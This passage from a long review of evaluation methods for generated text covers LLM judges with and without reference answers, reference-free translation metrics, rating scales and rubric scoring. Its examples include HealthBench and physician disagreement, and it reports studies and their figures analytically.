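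Every swapped reference in the experiment was false, so a judge that rejected "Bing Russell" was correct about the book, even though it failed at its task of grading against the reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o usefully reject a reference that had confused annuities with retirement accounts. Audits find many errors in answer keys, so an evaluator may not want a judge that always follows the reference. A sensible compromise is to have the judge apply the reference and report any disagreement separately, so that a person can check the key.

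### Judges that cling to the reference

A judge can also rely too much on the reference. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term *solution fixation* for a judge's tendency to penalise valid solutions because they differ from the reference. Their benchmark, ComplexEval, tests six judges for this and related biases.

One part of it contains 1,056 pairs of responses from 12 kinds of task. A reference raised every judge's accuracy on these pairs, by 0.6 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 4.7 points (DeepSeek-V3). Li and colleagues then altered the weaker response in each pair to imitate the reference and so exploit the judge's reliance on it. On the altered pairs, the reference lowered every judge's accuracy, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

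These effects are small compared with the general effect of the alterations. Altering the weaker responses lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy without a reference by 9.5 points, from 69.2% to 59.7%. Showing it the reference lowered accuracy by another 1.7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from weaknesses that the judge has with or without a reference.

The effect was much larger in a test of creative writing, where the judges scored single responses. Li and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if it raised a response's score by at least half a point. Alterations aimed at solution fixation succeeded 53% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8% for unaltered responses. The figures were 52% and 19% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and 19% and 4% for GPT-4o-mini.

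This experiment measures only half of what the term describes. It shows that fixation can raise f, since a response can gain points by resembling the reference. ComplexEval doesn't directly measure the other half, in which a good response loses points for being different, which would lower h.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to these biases, while Lee and colleagues found reasoning models better at applying a false reference. Both findings could be explained if reasoning models give the reference more weight. Such a judge would rarely ignore a correct reference, but it would also be more likely to overrate an answer that resembles the reference. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so this is only a plausible explanation. It suggests that training judges to follow references, as Lee and colleagues propose, could make fixation worse.

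Partial fixation is enough to reverse a ranking. Let *s* be the share of a system's acceptable answers that resemble the reference. Let h₁ be the judge's recognition rate for those answers and h₂ its recognition rate for the other acceptable ones. Then:

h = s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₂

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the good answers that resemble the reference, 60% of the good answers that don't, and no bad answers. System A gives acceptable answers on 75% of items, and 90% of those answers resemble the reference. The judge accepts about 92% of A's good answers (h ≈ 0.92), so A scores 69%. System B gives acceptable answers on 90% of items, but only a third of those answers resemble the reference. Its h is about 0.72, so it scores 65%. B scores lower than A despite being the better system, even though the judge accepts most good answers of both kinds. An evaluator who measured only the judge's overall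 accuracy would miss this, particularly if most of the test answers came from systems like A.

### A reference next to the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measures lost recognition more directly. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to look for factual errors in 310 news summaries whose sentences people had already labelled as correct or erroneous. Sometimes the judge also received the news article, a human-written reference summary, or both. A sentence counts as accepted if the judge didn't flag it.

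| The judge sees the summary and | Correct sentences accepted (h) | Erroneous sentences accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 20% | 7% |
| the reference | 15% | 5% |
| the article | 69% | 16% |
| the article and the reference | 30% | 7% |

When the judge was given a good reference along with the article, it flagged more sentences, both correct and incorrect. The share of correct sentences it accepted (the recognition rate, h) fell by more than half. The share of incorrect sentences it accepted (f) fell by less, so h − f dropped from 53 to 23 percentage points. If one system's summaries had 10 percentage points more correct sentences than another's, the measured gap would be about 5 points with the article alone and about 2 points with both texts.

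The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article include different facts. If a summary mentions an arrest that the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference will find no support for that sentence, even though the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference rather than the article because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, but they didn't test this explanation.

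The effect looks solid for this judge and this task. Two repetitions gave nearly the same results, and Kumar and colleagues had recorded the prediction before the run. The numbers look worse than they would in ordinary use because the judge read each summary three times and an error reported in any reading counted, which increased the number of wrongly flagged sentences in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, so a stronger judge might use the two texts better. The instructions were the same in every condition, so the experiment did not test how much it would help to tell the judge that the reference is only one good summary among many.

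On questions with one correct answer, the same judge did better with a reference. Kumar and colleagues gave it 500 pairs of correct and fabricated answers to factual questions and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on the two kinds, which is 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the source of the facts and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05, whereas on the summaries it had lowered it from 0.769 to 0.618. Part of the reference's advantage comes from correct answers mostly repeating it, but the judge also caught slightly more of the fabricated answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%). The source is therefore the better text to show the judge when many outputs are acceptable, but the reference is at least as good when only one answer is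 correct.

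## Judging without a reference

Most chatbot requests have no reference answer, but an evaluator can still have a model score the response from the request alone. This method seems to suit tasks with many good answers, because a response can't be marked wrong for differing from a stored one. The judging model still needs a standard for what counts as a good answer, though. If that standard is the answer it would have given itself, the evaluation still assumes one best answer, and nobody can read or correct that answer.

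### Forms of reference-free judging

The usual way to judge a translation without a reference is *quality estimation*. A metric takes the source sentence and the translation and predicts how people would rate the translation. COMET-QE, for example, works like COMET but without the reference. Quality estimation was originally meant to flag translations that a person should check, in cases where no reference exists.

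When a language model is the judge, the two main forms are again pointwise and pairwise, here called *direct rating* (often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10) and *pairwise preference*. Direct rating can give two equally good answers the same score, but a pairwise judge has to pick a winner unless its instructions allow a tie.

### The case against reference-free metrics

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that nobody should use such metrics to measure progress in translation or summarization. Their argument starts with what the metric receives. A translation model amounts to a function θ(x, y) that scores an output y for a source text x, plus a search for the output with the highest score:

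best output = the y that maximises θ(x, y)

A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores an output given only the source, so a developer can search for its highest-scoring output in the same way. A reference-based metric M(x, y, y*) needs the reference y* as well, which a system doesn't have while translating.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the system with the best possible score is already known, because it is the metric's own model combined with a good search. They also conclude that other systems score higher the more they resemble that model, and that a translation better than the one the metric scores highest loses points for being different, even if an expert wrote it.

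They tested this on COMET-QE and two other metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. QuestEval, a metric for summaries, generates questions from the document and from the summary, then checks how many from each can be answered correctly using the other.

Finding high-scoring outputs was easy. For Prism-src, the researchers ran its translation model in the ordinary way. For COMET-QE, they generated several translations with an existing system and kept the one that scored highest. From German to English, this scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 WMT competition. For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the document raised the score most. These outputs beat every competing system on the metric they targeted, but reference-based metrics often rated them average or worse.

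One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human translation (higher is better).

Human text generally scored poorly. In German-to-English translation, only one system in the competition had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and almost every summarization system beat the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE was less prone to giving human text low scores, probably because it was trained on human ratings.

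Deutsch and colleagues treated the outputs each metric scored highest as references and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. Across systems, this similarity correlated with the metric's scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. They conclude that using a reference-free metric is roughly the same as using a reference written by a model.

### Which parts still hold

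The logical part of the argument proves less than it seems to. An ideal human judge would also need only the source and the output, so by the same reasoning that judge would be a "generation model" whose outputs one could search for. This would be harmless, because the search would return excellent translations and the judge would score equally good ones equally. The harm comes from a metric's errors, which a search can find and exploit, as in the powerful cat example. The amount of harm depends on the metric's accuracy.

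The correlations aren't decisive either. If the outputs a metric scores highest are decent translations, good systems will produce output more like them than bad systems do, and will also score higher, even if the metric is unbiased. Deutsch and colleagues mention an earlier study of Prism-src that found no evidence that resemblance to the metric's highest-scoring outputs distorted the ranking of systems. They also had no human ratings of the outputs they found, and relied on reference-based metrics, which have the same weakness when a translation is better than the reference.

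The point about search matters more now than it did in 2020 and 2021, when all three metrics were introduced. Developers now often generate several answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, or use a judge's verdicts in training, as Shi and colleagues did. A high score from the same judge is then weak evidence of quality, because the system was optimized for that score.

In 2022 it was reasonable to treat a metric as biased if it scored human translations below machine ones, but such scores have become harder to interpret. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) write in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that machine translation now matches or exceeds human translation for some languages and domains, so those lower scores may be correct.

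### Translation metrics with and without a reference

Juraska and colleagues also compare the two modes directly. Their metric MetricX-25, Google's entry in the 2025 WMT evaluation task, is a 12-billion-parameter language model trained to predict human ratings of translations. The main version is a hybrid that works with or without a reference. The table shows how often its scores matched human judgments of which of two translations, or two systems, was better in data from the 2024 competition.

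| | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Average of nine pairs rated by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, without reference | 54.8% | 69.3% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Translations, with reference | 55.5% | 69.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Systems, without reference | 85.4% | 77.7% | 91.6% | 86.3% |
| Systems, with reference | 85.8% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 87.6% |

The reference helped by about one point at most, and it hurt slightly for English–Spanish. Versions trained only with references differed from those trained only without them by similar amounts, up to 2.2 points. Juraska and colleagues trained each version once and used the same data to choose the final models, so differences of less than a point mean little.

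The human raters for the three named language pairs worked from the source text and never saw a reference. This comparison is therefore fairer than the one in *No Free Labels*, where the analysts graded with the same references as the judge. The source seems to contain nearly everything that a metric with this much training on human ratings can use.

### Tool calls with and without a gold answer

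The results are less reassuring for general-purpose judges. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated voice assistants on Confetti, a benchmark in which the assistant should call a software tool to handle a customer's request. Each of the 313 requests used has a *gold call*, the benchmark's reference answer, which specifies a tool and its inputs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same responses with and without the gold call. The table shows the share of responses each judge accepted.

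| Assistant | GPT-5, with gold call | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with gold call | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 78.8% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.1% | 83.4% | 77.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 70.8% | 76.3% | 68.4% | 76.8% |

Both judges accepted more responses from every assistant when they didn't see the gold call. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the gold call leads judges to reject reasonable responses for minor differences. In one case, a user asks about the capital of Jamaica. The gold call is a database search, but the assistant answers directly that the capital is Kingston and describes the city. Both judges rejected this response when they saw the gold call and accepted it when they didn't.

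Acceptance rates alone can't show whether the judges recognised more good responses without the gold call (a higher h) or let more bad ones through (a higher f). Even the Jamaica answer, which is correct, is debatable, because a company might want its assistant to look up every fact. Without the gold call, the judge has to guess whether a lookup was expected.

Removing the gold call also changed GPT-5's top-ranked assistant from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to Qwen3-Omni. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live first both times, but the difference between the two judges' scores for that assistant grew from 3.2 to 8.1 points. Without the gold call, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it much higher than GPT-5 did, while their scores for each of the other assistants were within half a point of each other.

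Laskar and colleagues interpret this as a judge favouring its own model family. That fits only Gemini 2.5 Pro, since GPT-5 scored OpenAI's assistant slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro did when neither had the gold call. It's also possible that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right. In one case, a user wants a hotel in Portland and the assistant asks for dates before searching, whereas the gold call was an immediate search. Without the gold call, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the response and GPT-5 rejected it, and the human annotators agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 200 disagreements between the judges, two experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict 52% of the time. Establishing a bias would require checking the Gemini assistant's responses separately and showing that the extra acceptances were mostly mistakes.

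### Ratings that shift and bunch together

When judge models rate responses directly on a scale, they often give the same response different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judge models 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Each judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50%.

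The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Some strong judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both the same rating in 42.5%, and rated the rejected one higher in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which it rated the rejected response higher rose to 11.7%.

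Pairwise judging forces more distinctions, but it is awkward for long lists. Comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 judgments, and the results can contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Girrbach and colleagues' remedy is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible ratings instead of the single rating it outputs:

expected rating = Σ i · p(i)

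Here p(i) is the judge's probability of giving the rating i. If the judge puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 9, the expected rating is 8.3. This number is the same every time and rarely produces a tie. Using it raised average accuracy on preference benchmarks by up to five points, compared with ordinary ratings whose ties the researchers broke at random.

Those benchmarks include only pairs with a clear winner, so a tie always counts against the judge. When a task has several good answers, however, a tie may be the right verdict. Finer scores help separate good answers from bad ones, but they can also turn a negligible preference into a consistent one. Suppose a second answer is just as good as the one above, and the judge gives it an 80% probability of rating 8 and a 20% probability of rating 9. The most likely rating is 8 for both answers, but the expected rating is 8.3 for the first and 8.2 for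 the second. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer would choose the first every time.

### When people like the answers about equally

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested scorers on this kind of case. They took 50 open-ended requests from real conversations and had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per request, for a total of 750 rated responses. They also collected 25 comparative ratings for each of 500 pairs of responses. They then checked how well the scores of judges, reward models and ordinary language models tracked the human ratings. An ordinary model's score was based on how predictable the text was to the model.

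The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings, for all items and for the subsets in which people rated the responses most alike.

| Scorer | All 750 responses | 598 with similar ratings | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Reward model based on Tulu 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Reward model INF-ORM 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
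| Predictability to Tulu 3 70B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Correlations were also lower for the responses that people disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges and reward models are poorly calibrated when answers are similar in quality or people's preferences differ.

The drop is weak evidence for this. Correlations shrink whenever the items become more alike, even if the scorer is equally accurate. If the average ratings roughly follow a bell curve, removing the most extreme fifth reduces their standard deviation by about a third. By the standard formula for this effect, that reduction alone would lower a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.30, close to the 0.28 observed for GPT-4o.

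Correlation is also the wrong measure for the problem Jiang and colleagues describe, where reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally. A perfect scorer would give such answers nearly the same score, and its correlation with the small remaining differences in human ratings could be close to zero. A better test would compare the score gap between answers with the same average human rating to the gap between good and bad answers.

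The low correlations on the full sets are the more solid result. On pairs, GPT-4o tracked human preferences less well than the predictability of the text did, whichever of the 56 tested language models was used to measure it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

### Where the judge's preference comes from

Without a reference, a judge has to rely on its own sense of a good answer. This leads to errors on questions with one answer, as it did when Krumdick and colleagues' judges graded questions they had themselves answered incorrectly. When there are many good answers, the judge may instead favor those that suit its taste. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, cite earlier findings that judges prefer text resembling their own output, and therefore consider it circular to have a language model rate how similar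 language models' outputs are.

Using judges from several companies removes this bias only if their preferences differ. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4% (some responses offered several metaphors). If judges favor responses similar to their own, a panel of these models would tend to agree that the river is best, and their agreement would look like evidence of quality.

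That step is a conjecture, because neither group measured whether judges rate river metaphors higher. Researchers also dispute how similar the responses are. Jiang and colleagues count two responses as converging when they score above 0.8 on a measure of textual similarity, and 61% of pairs did in one test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that express different ideas also score above 0.8, so the measure overstates the convergence, though some remains. Neither study has a human baseline, and people might choose the river just as often, since it is a very old metaphor for time.

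### Testing whether a judge accepts several answers

A judge can agree with people overall and still favor some kinds of good answer over others. A direct test for this would start with requests that have several kinds of answer people have confirmed are equally good. For a metaphor about time, these could be comparisons to rivers, pickpockets and glaciers. People and several model families, including the judge's own, should write the answers, and each kind should also include versions with a deliberate flaw.

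If the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the evaluator can then compare h and f across kinds of answer and across sources. Both rates matter, because a judge that accepts everything has the same h for every kind. If the judge gives ratings, the average difference in rating between equally good kinds should be small compared with the difference between sound and flawed versions.

In pairwise tests, the evaluator should use pairs on which people split about evenly, and show the judge each pair in both orders. A judge without a preference would call a tie or choose each kind of response about half the time. Over 100 independent pairs, choosing one kind 55 times could easily happen by chance, but choosing it 70 times would be strong evidence of a preference.

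A judge can pass the pass-or-fail test but fail the pairwise one. It might accept every good river answer and every good pickpocket answer, yet choose the river answer whenever it compares the two. That judge can still estimate how often a system answers acceptably. But if a developer uses it to select answers or train a model, the pickpocket answers will gradually disappear.

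## Scoring by a list of criteria

A rubric lets an evaluator describe good answers instead of writing one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of rubric. In the finest-grained kind, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer says when to see a doctor. Answers that meet the same criteria get the same score, however much they differ otherwise, so a rubric can in principle cover more acceptable answers than anyone could list. How well it covers them depends on who chose the criteria and which answers they had in mind.

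### How the points add up

Each criterion carries a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A person or an LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets. The usual score, as given by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) in *Rubricon*, is:

score = (points of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a user writes, "I drive a lorry at night and I've slept badly for two weeks. What should I do? Keep it short." The rubric gives 5 points for a sensible change of habit, 2 for naming or asking about a likely cause, and 3 for saying when to see a doctor. It subtracts 6 points for recommending alcohol.

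| Answer | Habit | Cause | Doctor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to bed at the same time after every shift. Did this start with stress at work? See a doctor if it lasts a month. | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10/10 |
| Late coffee may be keeping you awake, so stop drinking it halfway through the shift. See a doctor if you wake up gasping. | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10/10 |
| Don't drive while you're drowsy, and ask for a few days off the road. Darken your bedroom. See a doctor if it lasts a month. | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8/10 |

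The first two answers give different advice and both get full marks. The third is arguably the best, because it deals with the danger of driving while tired. But no criterion mentions driving, and the sentence about it replaced one about the cause. An answer that matched the first and also recommended a nightcap would score (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4.

An answer with serious faults can score below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) raises such scores to zero for each conversation, while *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, leaves them negative. If scores stop at zero, a dangerous answer lowers a system's score no more than an empty one does.

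### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, applies this method to health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote two of these criteria. An answer gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria they used describe faults. HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which recur across many conversations.

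*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians chose and weighted these criteria without explaining their priorities. It derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes the reasons easier to trace but doesn't help a good answer that the guideline writers never considered.

GPT-4.1 does the grading, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against physicians' on the consensus criteria. OpenAI measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

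So the grader applies these criteria about as consistently as a physician would, but physicians aren't very consistent. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers in 78 cases, and their scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks is 1.

The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas most of the 48,562 criteria each apply to only one conversation. It tests whether the grader applies a criterion correctly, so it would not reveal that a rubric lacks a criterion about driving.

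### Where physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' verdicts from this check. Each case is one criterion applied to one response. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case has two judgments, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

They then divided the variance in the verdicts (met or not met) by source. Differences between physicians explained 2.4%, so a few harsh or lenient graders do not explain the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

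Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgment, but some of it must come from the responses, since some responses meet a criterion and others don't. If two physicians differ on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement still accounts for about 60% of the variance. Part of that disagreement could be inconsistency by individual physicians, but nobody can tell how much because no physician judged the same case twice.

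The more useful finding is about why physicians disagree. In a separate process, physicians working as a group had tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

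An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of a split were about two and a half times the baseline. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference to those odds. One possible reason is that a criterion can require an answer to state that the evidence is unclear, and physicians can agree on whether it does so even if they would choose different treatments.

This suggests that people who write test items should supply the facts that a verdict depends on. If a user asks about taking ibuprofen and the item omits the user's age and other medicines, one physician may accept ordinary dosing advice and another may reject it. Adding those facts removes the problem, unless the item is meant to test whether the system asks for them, in which case the criterion should explicitly award points for asking. HealthBench's context-seeking theme consists of such conversations, and its split rate of 30.0%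 is the highest of the seven themes.

Better items would leave most of the disagreement in place. The tags explain only about 3% of the variance in whether physicians split, so they barely help predict an individual case. But if better writing brought the third group down to the baseline, the split rate across these 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, which could still be worthwhile. This assumes that the missing context causes the splits, and the study shows only that the two are correlated.

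### Long lists and good answers

A low rubric score doesn't always mean an answer is bad. Tkachenko and colleagues reproduce two replies to a user whose friend has eaten peanuts and has a swelling throat. Both tell the user to call emergency services immediately, to use an EpiPen if there is one, and not to rely on over-the-counter medicine. The replies scored 0.208 and 0.338 on the physicians' HealthBench rubric. Such scores can easily arise when a rubric gives points for completeness but the user needs a short answer. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the summaries that Google shows above its search results, which earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but 21.6% of those for completeness.

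*ClinConsensus* provides a more systematic test because Zheng and colleagues also scored answers written by physicians. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria on average. Eleven language models met between 39.6% and 52.1%.

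The two sets of figures come from different graders, with GPT-5.1 grading the models. Lenient grading doesn't explain the models' lead, because GPT-5.1 was the stricter grader. In a separate comparison, it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

The models may have given more complete advice than busy doctors do. Some criteria probably also required things a competent doctor would reasonably leave out. The general criteria that guided the rubric authors include naming the guidelines behind the advice and, where appropriate, explaining how to use public health insurance. To tell these two explanations apart, other physicians would have to rate the same answers without seeing the rubric.

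Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average to set a threshold. Their main score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria, then rises in equal steps to full credit at 30. The median physician answer met 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. This supports their description of the threshold as a measure of coverage and not a standard for clinical use.

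Even a long list can miss what matters. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model write criteria for four legal due-diligence tasks, for which senior lawyers had already written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. The model's full pool covered 87.6% of the lawyers' criteria, but the 60 that an automatic method chose as the best covered only 34.9%. The method favoured criteria that resembled many others, so a need that came up only once, like the lorry driver's, would tend to rank low.

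The same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, and no human checked the matches. The measure also treats each rubric the lawyers wrote as the only right one, so a useful criterion they did not think of adds nothing to the score.

### Criteria taken from one reference answer

Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model derive them from a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, using an LLM judge to score its answers against such rubrics. The table shows the trained model's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

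| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, a rubric made from a reference worked better than the reference itself, and about as well as a rubric written by physicians. This is good evidence that references contain knowledge a rubric writer needs, but it doesn't show that the rubrics are fair to other good answers, because HealthBench, like the benchmarks used to test training with BLEU, doesn't measure variety.

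One published training example shows how a choice in the reference answer becomes a rule. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), explains that a partial correction is safer, and recommends about 150 mEq. That reasoning would support a range of doses, but the rubric includes an "essential" criterion that requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq.

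Gunjal and colleagues tried a version of the reward that adds up the points for each criterion. With that version's weights, an answer that justified a different partial dose and met every other criterion would earn 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 0.81. An otherwise identical answer that gave 150 mEq would earn 1, so training would push the model towards 150 mEq.

Some criteria don't come from the reference. For one chemistry question, the reference was a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria repeats this. The other six are about the explanation, so the model must have based them on the question or its own knowledge.

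Tkachenko and colleagues saw the same carry-over when they tried to improve their rubrics. One model compared candidate answers with an expert's answer and listed their flaws, and another turned the flaws into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so they warn against this step. They give no figures for how often this happened.

Instructions to the rubric writer might help. The prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) describes the reference as "authoritative context, not content to be copied", but it also includes an instruction to penalize answers that fall short of the reference's quality. To follow both, a model has to separate an answer's quality from the choices it makes, and that separation was missing in the bicarbonate example.

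*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instead tests each proposed criterion on alternative answers. In its example, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and the researchers' system rejects a criterion that requires two separate steps of reasoning. When the system edits a two-step answer to break this rule, the answer loses its whole justification and gets worse, which supports the criterion. But another answer justifies 29 in one step, as the only option not divisible by 3, and splitting that step in two doesn't improve it. The same test could remove the 150 mEq rule if the system generated an answer with another defensible dose and judged it equally good.

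### Agreement between graders and fairness to answers

A common argument for rubrics is that they make graders agree. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations answered the questions and graded all the answers. The choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores.

Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. A further experiment on twelve of the questions separated the two and measured agreement by the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges.

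| The judges see | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change agreement among the judges, but removing the official answer as well reduced it sharply. In this experiment, the judges agreed because they were all comparing answers with the same text.

In other studies, the criteria mattered more. In Ma and colleagues' study of proofs, the marking scheme helped the graders more than the official solution did. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a similar result for GPT-5 on German law exams. But GPT-5.1 agreed less with the human graders when it was given the same materials.

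None of this shows that the graders are fair to an unexpected answer. Suppose six judges apply the 150 mEq rule to an answer that justifies another dose. All six would mark the criterion as not met, so they would agree perfectly and a good answer would lose points. Lin's experiment could not have detected this mistake because no person graded the answers, and the only accuracy checks were that the official answers scored close to full marks and empty ones scored zero. On the essays, which leave the most room for different good answers, the judges gave all six writers nearly the same mark whatever materials the writers had.

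Rubrics can also miss quality that people see. Nagl describes a study in which practising attorneys judged legal answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they scored answers with rubrics. The intended levels differed in every respect at once, which makes an overall comparison unusually easy, and nobody had validated the rubrics. Even so, the low correlation is striking because attorneys had written the rubrics for these tasks.

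Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark an alternative solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on such solutions. One difficulty is that a different line of argument can change which criteria apply. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for question A and 6 for question B, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who defensibly answers no has nothing to write about B and can earn at most 4 of the 10 points. If the examiner drops B and marks the answer out of 4, a much shorter answer can get full marks.

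Nagl recommends giving points for the argument instead of the conclusion, and writing a separate set of criteria for each foreseeable route, with weights that reflect equal performance. The examiner could reserve up to a tenth of the points for a sound solution that nobody foresaw, and give a written reason for awarding those points. A model grader can flag such an answer, but a person has to read it and decide what it is worth.

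## When raters disagree: gold labels and label distributions

When two physicians applied the same HealthBench criterion to the same answer, they disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. Evaluators usually combine conflicting ratings into one gold label before scoring. If the conflict came from a mistake, this makes the label more reliable. But if both ratings are reasonable, using one gold label treats one of them as wrong, just as using a single reference answer penalizes good answers that differ from it.

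Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, call this practice a "consensus trap" and object that it treats human disagreement as technical noise. Some disagreement is noise, but it is difficult to tell which disagreements are.

### How several ratings become one label

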